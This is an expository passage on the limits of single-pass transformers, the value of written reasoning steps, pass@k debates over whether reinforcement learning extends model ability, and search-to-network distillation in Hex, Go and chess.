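Researchers care about the cups because many ordinary tasks have the same structure. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), each chess move, variable assignment in a program, or exchange between characters in a story can count as an update of this kind, and applying the updates in order corresponds to multiplying elements of an algebraic structure. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) states that any other tracking task in the same family can be converted into tracking five or more objects.

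### What a single pass can compute

To prove that no other method fits into one pass either, theorists replace the network with a circuit, a simpler object made of gates that each take in some bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

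The important class of problems here is TC⁰. Its circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates and also threshold gates, which check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1:

$$\theta_{\ge k}(x_1, \dots, x_m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + \dots + x_m \ge k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate may have any number of inputs. The circuit's size may grow polynomially with the input length $n$ (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, but not like $2^n$), while its depth must stay the same for all input lengths.

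Circuits this shallow can still count, multiply and divide long numbers, and add up a long list of them. They can also tell whether a light is on after a thousand presses of the switch, because the order of the presses doesn't matter and counting them is enough. The theory therefore does not explain why Nye and colleagues' models failed at eight-digit sums without a scratchpad. A shallow network can in principle compute those sums, but the models did not learn to.

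Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass of a transformer, the standard network design behind language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰. For every position in the text at the same time, each layer takes a weighted average of information from other positions and passes the result through a small network. Threshold circuits can do the multiplications, long sum and division needed for the average at constant depth. If one layer corresponds to a circuit of depth $c$, then $L$ layers correspond to depth $cL$, however long the question is.

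The proof assumes that the network stores each number in a limited number of bits, proportional to $\log n$. It places transformers in "uniform" TC⁰, where a single simple program has to generate the circuits for all input lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond those used in practice. Real networks are less precise than the proof allows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, a single pass falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no threshold gates and cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

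Tracking the five cups is a problem in a class called NC¹. The circuits for this class have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow in proportion to $\log n$, as merging the swaps in rounds requires. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the problem is complete for NC¹, so if constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits can't solve everything in NC¹. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through lists of every length in one pass, whatever its weights are. This argument doesn't apply to four or fewer cups, because their rearrangements break down into simpler parts in which order doesn't matter, and shallow circuits can make use of that.

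Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will probably have the same weakness. Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because the network processes all the tokens of a text at the same time. Older recurrent networks process one token after another and carry a summary forward, so they perform a new dependent step for each swap. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a recurrent network learned to combine such rearrangements with a single layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. The recurrent network did this without writing out intermediate steps, which shows that the extra steps can also take place inside a network.

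### What written steps add

Each token a transformer writes goes through all the layers again in the next pass, which Li and colleagues describe as resetting the depth to zero. They proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates. At each step, the model looks up a gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, then computes and writes the gate's output. They think this also explains why Wei and colleagues saw no benefit when models wrote dots before answering, since dots contain no intermediate results for later passes to use.

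The number of steps makes a large difference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can solve with different amounts of writing, under a small change to the standard design and the usual conjectures about complexity:

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
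| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most, with no concrete example known |
| About $n$ | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Any polynomial number, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P |

Li and colleagues explain why a handful of steps adds so little. If each step is one bit, ten steps can produce only 1,024 possible chains. A wide enough network could check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, without writing anything out. With 1,000 steps there are $2^{1000}$ possible chains, which is too many to check this way.

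These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Even shallow models learned the task when they wrote out steps, but without those steps accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

Models that train on written steps also see far more information about the task, so Li and colleagues added a control. The control model had to predict the running result at each point in the input, but never received its own predictions back as input. It still failed on the rearrangements, despite having the extra information without the extra depth. The same control worked well up to a reasonable length on sums where only the remainder after division by 7 counts, a problem within TC⁰. This is strong evidence that depth matters,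 not just the extra information. One weakness is that the researchers scored the written steps by giving the model the correct earlier steps and checking whether it predicted each next one, instead of letting it write the whole chain itself.

### How long a question has to be

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while real questions have a definite length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged in 2022 that a transformer might solve short instances of these problems easily. Three years later they calculated how short. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed transformers that track any system with a fixed number of states by repeating a block of layers, and found that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, the limit rises to about 440,000. Both figures fit the formula

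$$L \approx 4 \log_2 n + 5$$

so every four additional layers double the length that a network can handle. For the problem of deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected, 32 layers suffice for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

Large language models already have dozens of layers. If an 80-layer model loses the ball after 30 swaps when it answers immediately, the theorem about fixed depth does not explain the failure. The model may not have learned the right method in training, or it may use much of its depth on other things, such as understanding the sentences. The construction does have experimental support, though. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on tasks of this type, the depth the models needed closely matched the calculation.

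The same paper also supports the premise that training cannot simply store the answers. Widening a network is a poor substitute for deepening it, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length $n$. Written steps are also less efficient than layers, because their number must grow faster than $\log n$. But a chain of thought can be longer for one question than for the next, while developers fix the number of layers when they build a standard model.

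Some problems would be too hard even for a network whose depth grows with $\log n$. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem "inherently serial" only if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it at a depth that grows like some fixed power of $\log n$. The five cups problem does not qualify, because merging swaps in rounds is fast enough. The circuit value problem, finding the output of a given circuit for a given input, is the standard example of one that probably does. Each gate depends on earlier ones, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. A network would need depth that grows much faster than $\log n$ to solve this problem, so adding a few layers would help little.

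Liu and colleagues propose that many important problems belong in this category, including simulating moving bodies, choosing good actions over many steps, and answering mathematical questions. Their evidence is strongest for simulations. In a system called Rule 110, eight rules determine each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row above. Rule 110 can run any computer program, so predicting a distant row is as hard to speed up as running an arbitrary program.

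Their case for mathematics is weaker. They note that solving a grade-school word problem means working out quantities in the right order, which resembles evaluating a circuit. The resemblance matters for word problems of unlimited length, but a typical problem takes only a few steps. A network with many layers could in principle do those steps in one pass, so PaLM's improvement on such problems when it wrote out its reasoning does not follow from the theory.

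The theorems also concern worst cases. A single pass counts as failing if it gets some lists of swaps wrong, even if it handles nearly all the lists that people write. Ordinary text often contains shortcuts. A story may repeat who is holding the coin, so the reader can ignore everything before that. Merrill and colleagues proved that following a chess game whose moves are given only as starting and ending squares is as hard as following five cups. The usual notation also names the piece, which they note may make the task easier. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most instances in practice, or find a close enough answer.

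Finally, the results depend on conjectures. Nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. This is probably the least serious of the objections, since the conjectures' failure would be a major upset in complexity theory. It matters far more whether the questions people ask are long enough, and free enough of shortcuts, for the theorems to apply.

### Serial steps, total computation and search

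In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown uses Sudoku to describe someone trying possibilities and recognising the right one. Liu and colleagues instead use it to describe a puzzle in which each blank depends on others, so the solver has to fill them in one after another. People who say that hard questions need deliberation may mean that these questions need more steps in sequence, more computation in total, or a search among alternatives. An argument for one of these claims is easily mistaken for an argument for all three.

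If the conjectures hold, the theorems support the claim about sequential steps for long enough inputs. Following the ball through eight swaps takes eight small updates, with no alternatives to compare and very little computation in total.

They give much less support to the claim about total computation. Merging the swaps in rounds takes more work than following the ball, yet it finishes sooner. A transformer that writes its steps uses more computation overall, because every token requires another pass through a large network, but a small recurrent network can do the same job with little computation. A system can also compute much more without getting deeper. A majority vote over 64 chains uses about 64 times as much computation as one chain, but each chain stays the same length. Liu and colleagues prove something similar about diffusion models, which produce an output by repeatedly removing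 noise from it. If the network inside such a model is limited to TC⁰, under certain assumptions even infinitely many rounds of noise removal leave the whole system within TC⁰.

The theory gives the least support to the claim about search. The game of 24 has at most 3,888 possible sequences of three operations each, and fewer when numbers repeat, as in 3, 3, 8 and 8. A machine with 3,888 processors could try them all in the time it takes to try one. Unlike the cups problem, this one has many sequences to try but few steps in each. Theorems about growing inputs do not apply to it because every puzzle has exactly four numbers. They do not apply to standard Sudoku either, because its grid always has 81 squares.

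For search problems that do grow, the theorems imply limits on chain of thought as well as on a single pass. A well-known example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and Sudoku on ever larger grids is equally hard. Under the usual conjectures, a single pass cannot solve satisfiability in general. But a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps solves only the problems in P, and most theorists believe that satisfiability is not among them. If they are right, a chain of thought of any feasible length would also fail on the worst cases. Liu and colleagues accept that for problems beyond P, the amount of computation becomes the main obstacle. Brown's case for search therefore has to rest on experience. Many practical problems are easier than the worst case, checking an answer often takes less computation than finding one,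 and models have done better when they could consider more options.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments that compare sequential steps with parallel computation. Aggarwal and Welleck found that on four collections of competition mathematics, longer chains of thought consistently beat majority votes that used the same number of tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer chains also beat voting on a test of doctoral-level science questions, where the benefit of voting levelled off. Extra tokens cannot explain the first result, since both methods used the same number, but depth, search or both could. A model that writes one long chain can build on its earlier results, and it can also notice a mistake and try a different approach, which the separate chains in a vote cannot do for one another.

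## The case that training only draws out reasoning the model already had

Most comparisons between ordinary and reasoning models give each model one attempt per problem. By that measure, o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems and GPT-4o solved 9%. But a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts scores almost the same as one that never solves it, so two models can score very differently on single attempts even when both can reach the same solutions. Some researchers think reasoning training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

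A model samples its chain of thought token by token from a learned policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each next token. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, but GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails. On this view, training makes good chains more frequent but adds none that the model could not already write. The jump in scores from instruction-tuned to reasoning models would then partly reflect greater reliability, and would be weaker evidence about a limit of learned ability than it appears.

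### Giving credit for rare successes

To separate ability from reliability, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $N$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

Nobody knows $p_i$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how likely a random selection of $k$ samples is to include at least one of them:

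$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four samples, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 80% of the problems every time and the other 20% never.

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 80% |
| 79 | 79.7% | 80% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 80% |
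| 256 | 99.4% | 80% |

With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is forty times the base model's. The curves cross at $k$ = 80 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model still fails on a fifth of them.

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Test cases can often do this for a program, but a student in an exam has no such check. A majority vote is unlikely to help when only 2% of the samples are correct. Pass@k at large $k$ therefore measures which solutions a model can produce at all, and is a poor measure of how useful the model is.

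### Base models overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, the base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Other groups had already released the trained versions, most of which used GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. For programming and for mathematics with pictures, the starting points were mostly instruction-tuned models, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable on those tasks. One programming model started from a distilled version of R1.

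Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens (32,768 for some programming tests). The largest $k$ was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the test.

The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem ($k$ = 1). The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then, according to the researchers, overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k$ = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still ended up behind.

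The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems:

| Training with GRPO | Olympiad-level, 1 attempt | Olympiad-level, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
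| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The table shows a very large gain with one attempt, no clear gain with 256, and a decline as training continued. These figures do not quite support the claim that base models always do better at large $k$. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500. In a comparison of six learning algorithms, all six ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the olympiad-level problems. The differences are small, and a base model at 96% leaves little room for improvement.

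It also shows how much more reliable the model could still become. The base model solved 69.1% of the olympiad-level problems at least once in 256 attempts, but even after 450 steps of training, the model solved only 28.3% in a single attempt.

Yue and colleagues then looked at which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

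Solving the same problems does not necessarily mean solving them in the same way, so the researchers also measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Perplexity, the usual measure, comes from the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in a response $y$ to a question $x$:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

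The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the responses the base model was most likely to generate. The researchers concluded that the base model's distribution already contained these lines of reasoning. This evidence is thin, since it comes from 16 responses by each model to only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can stay low even if the base model was unlikely to produce a decisive one. A single token that the base model would choose once in 1,000 times raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 0.7%.

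The contrast with distillation is more convincing. A Qwen model trained on R1's written solutions stayed well above its base model at every $k$ tested, so pass@k can detect when training expands a model's ability.

On the project's website, Yue and colleagues say they are not claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting point, and they accept that larger models and more training data might change the result. Most of the models they tested are small compared with commercial systems. In a later NeurIPS talk, they reported that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, which they describe as close to the frontier in reasoning, gave the same result.

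### Better results from the same weights

If the base model already has the ability, it should be possible to bring it out without reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do so by changing only how they sampled from the model. They reasoned that if training merely sharpens the model's distribution, making likely texts likelier and unlikely ones rarer, then sampling from a sharpened distribution should work about as well. They raised the probability of each whole text $x$ to a power:

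$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ = 4, the value they used, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sharpening the distribution over whole texts differs from lowering the temperature, the common way to make a model less random, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose that opening A leads to one text with a probability of 40%, while opening B leads to three texts with a probability of 20% each. Ordinary sampling chooses A 40% of the time. With $\alpha$ = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probability of each opening, so it compares 0.4² with 0.6² and chooses A only 31% of the time. Sharpening whole texts squares the probability of each text, so it compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2² and chooses A 57% of the time. It therefore favours openings that lead to one likely text over openings that lead to several less likely ones.

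Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model write a new version from there on. It replaces the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability

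$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. After ten such proposals, the model writes the next block. The procedure uses no verifier and no correct answers, only the model's own probabilities.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, the results were:

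| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole texts | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

GRPO gained 28.9 points on MATH500. Lowering the temperature gained 19.4 points without any training, and the new sampling method, which sharpens the distribution over whole texts, gained 25.2. On the same problems, the new method kept the variety that GRPO lost. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every $k$ greater than 1 and eventually matched the base model's as $k$ grew.

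The method replaces training with test-time compute, generating about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The solutions compared were also short, averaging 671 tokens on MATH500 for the GRPO model and 600 for the base model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much longer chains that R1 writes. GRPO was also a weak baseline for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. It hardly improved the model on MATH500 and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which makes the new method's 73.2% look more impressive than it is.

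Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened inside the network instead. They used a small network to group sentences from reasoning models' chains of thought by the internal activity behind them, with each group corresponding to a kind of reasoning step. For each group they looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, and a reasoning model's activity on the same text determines which vector to apply and when.

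In a revised version of the paper, the researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closed. For the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, the hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap, although steering was applied to only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. With steering, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to its trained counterpart's 97.2%. For the other five, which had learned partly or entirely by imitating written solutions, the average was only about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation also changes the steps. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture the effects of imitation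 less well.

Control experiments on two of the pairs support the method. The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap, but it closed only 20 to 28% when the program chose the kind of step at random. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

But the hybrid still needs the trained model for its timing. It also closed only 49 to 60% of the gap on competition problems for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Knowing when to use a skill, beyond knowing how, may be much of what makes a problem hard.

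### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would find the right answer to about 64% of them.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also manually checked solutions to the hardest problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound chain of thought. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that seemed easy to guess, they found a sound chain from the base model for five of six problems, not counting a seventh that was unclear. They found one from the trained model for four of six.

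These are small samples, and it is harder than it looks to tell whether a chain is sound. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The base model sets up a valid equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73.

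*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The researchers used a smaller reasoning model to check each chain several times, and inspected some of its verdicts by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had tested.

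The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised its solutions. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, perhaps because training covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

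The result depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues say training may instead have taught the model to write chains in which this particular judge finds no errors. Their programming results avoid this problem because correctness is checked with tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@k than the distilled model it started from on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, at up to 1,024 attempts.

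AceReason's developers had reported four AIME problems that it solved and its starting model did not, given 64 attempts each. Yue and colleagues then sampled the starting model more and found correct solutions to all four, though one took 5,120 attempts. A solution that rare is technically within the model's range, but using it requires a reliable verifier and a great deal of computation.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers alone can improve reasoning. They assume that a sound chain is more likely than a faulty one to end in the right answer. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Under GRPO, a sound chain receives an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44 ≈ +1.5,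 and a faulty one receives (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44 ≈ −0.4. Training therefore favours sound chains, even though the reward checks only the final answer.

This stops working once the model always gets the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model reached that point on most of its training questions after about 400 steps. On the typical question, only about 70% of its correct answers came with a sound chain of thought.

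### When training does extend ability

*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, suggested that the experiments that found no new ability may have stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers speculated that earlier runs had often covered a single subject and ended before the model had really begun to explore. The ProRL researchers reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also acknowledged a loss of ability as measured by pass@k. The decline that Yue and colleagues saw over 450 steps is not conclusive, because their run used only 2,000 mathematics problems.

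Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution requires 40 correct decisions and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each decision to 95%, the trained model will solve the problem 13% of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but no practical amount of sampling would have produced the whole solution.

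Training on this problem alone would not help, since the model would never earn a reward. But it might learn to make the decisions more reliably by training on shorter problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether models can extend their range in this way. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial base model knows exactly what its training text contained, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems whose difficulty they could set by the number of arithmetic operations.

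Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if every step and the answer were correct. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but never pass@128, just as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed even with 128 attempts. Training on much harder problems did not bring the same gains.

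Zhang and colleagues think the choice of problems explains the conflicting results. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble material already covered in pretraining, so reinforcement learning adds little there except reliability. It can extend the range of problems a model can solve when the training problems are just beyond what the model does well. In the NeurIPS talk, Yang Yue's group cited this study as one possible way past the limit they had found.

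The experiments also show that the success of reinforcement learning depends on earlier training. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the same kind of arithmetic to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school, when none or only 0.1% of the pretraining examples came from the new setting. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems there. Adding an intermediate stage of training on problems near the edge of the model's ability improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, for the same amount of computation. The experiments used very small models and a single family of artificial problems, so the 1% threshold may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text.

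### The base model writes its steps too

None of these experiments shows that immediate answers are enough, because the base models also wrote out their working. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompts, including one for step-by-step reasoning. The solution about the town is roughly 1,000 tokens long. Partway through, the model gets a negative number of residents, rejects it as impossible and starts again.

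A pass@256 score reflects 256 separate written deliberations and a perfect verifier to choose among them. The argument from fixed depth concerns a single forward pass, so these scores don't affect it.

Yue and colleagues tested immediate answers in one part of their study, to find AIME problems that were easy to guess. They prompted the 7-billion-parameter base model to answer without reasoning and removed the 12 problems, out of 30, that it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. They treated those successes as luck and did not plot how immediate answers improve with more attempts.

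## The case that direct answers can catch up

Some researchers expect direct answers to keep improving, because each problem that a search solves can become a training example for a network that answers directly. On this view, a problem needs deliberation only until a network learns to answer it directly, so any list of such problems applies only to the networks that existed when it was written.

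The process can also repeat. A network that has learned from a search can guide the next search towards promising options, and that search finds better solutions, which make better training examples. Each round can increase the number of problems the network answers directly, until it reaches the limits proved for fixed-depth networks, which still apply to long enough problems.

Board games are a good place to test this, because the same network can play with and without search, and ratings measure the difference.

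### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned the idea into an algorithm called expert iteration. It has a slow "expert", which is a tree search, and a fast "apprentice", which is a neural network. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it prefers.
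3. A new apprentice learns to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search. To choose each move, it simulated 10,000 games from the current position, gave more simulations to moves that had done well so far, and played the move it had tried most often. It finished the simulated games with random moves, so it needed no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules.

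The apprentice learned from how the search had divided its simulations among the moves. If $n(s,a)$ of the $n(s)$ simulations from position $s$ began with move $a$, the loss for an apprentice $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An apprentice that learned only which move the search had chosen predicted those choices about equally well, but its Elo rating was about 50 points lower. On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

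$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 50 points therefore means scoring 57%, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. The division of simulations shows when two moves are almost equally good, so the apprentice can concentrate on the positions where a mistake is costly.

After training on 400,000 positions, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. The apprentice ran its network once where the search simulated 10,000 games.

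The researchers then built the apprentice into the search, which chose the next move to simulate by the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

The first term is the average result of the simulations that used the move. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the third adds a bonus based on the probability the apprentice assigns to the move. With $w$ = 100, the value they used, a probability of 0.5 gives a starting bonus of 50, and a probability of 0.01 gives a starting bonus of 1. After 999 simulations, the bonus of 50 has shrunk to 0.05. The apprentice's probabilities therefore guide the search at first, but the choice of move depends increasingly on the simulation results.

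The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. The apprentice had matched the plain search, but the guided search was already far ahead of both. As training continued, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts.

### The same network with and without search

Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues independently developed a version of this loop for Go, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. Its network learned to predict the moves its own search selected and the winner of each game. According to Anthony and colleagues, training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex program.

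After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. The Elo formula implies that the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, though this extrapolation is too rough to take literally.

But AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, used search and had a rating of 3,144. Two years later, a network playing without search had nearly caught up with it. The network was rated only 89 points lower, so its expected score against AlphaGo Fan would be 37% of the points in a match. By then, play with search had reached a rating about 2,000 points above AlphaGo Fan's.

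### What training can buy

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search in the game Hex. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and saved copies throughout training. He then had the copies play on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. A search of one position is just the network's judgment of the current board.

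Multiplying the training computation by ten allowed a player to cut its computation during play by a factor of about fifteen without getting weaker. For a fixed playing strength, this means roughly

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

because $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. Replacing a 512-position search with the network's immediate judgment would therefore take about 200 times as much training.

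Jones had expected training to take much more compute than search during play for the same gain in strength. His explanation for the difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might face.

The experiment has two limits. First, every network trained on the results of 64-position searches, so more training also meant more search. The exchange rate therefore shows only that a developer can do the searching beforehand. Second, the minimum computation needed to train a program to perfect play rose about sevenfold each time Jones added a row and a column to the board. His fastest program learned perfect 9×9 play in just under three hours on one graphics processor. If the trend continued to the 13×13 boards that human tournaments often use, the same training would need about 2,400 times as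 much computation, or 300 days on that processor.

### Chess from a single look

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the most direct attempt to train a fast network to reproduce the results of a search. They took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

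The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that nobody has played. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

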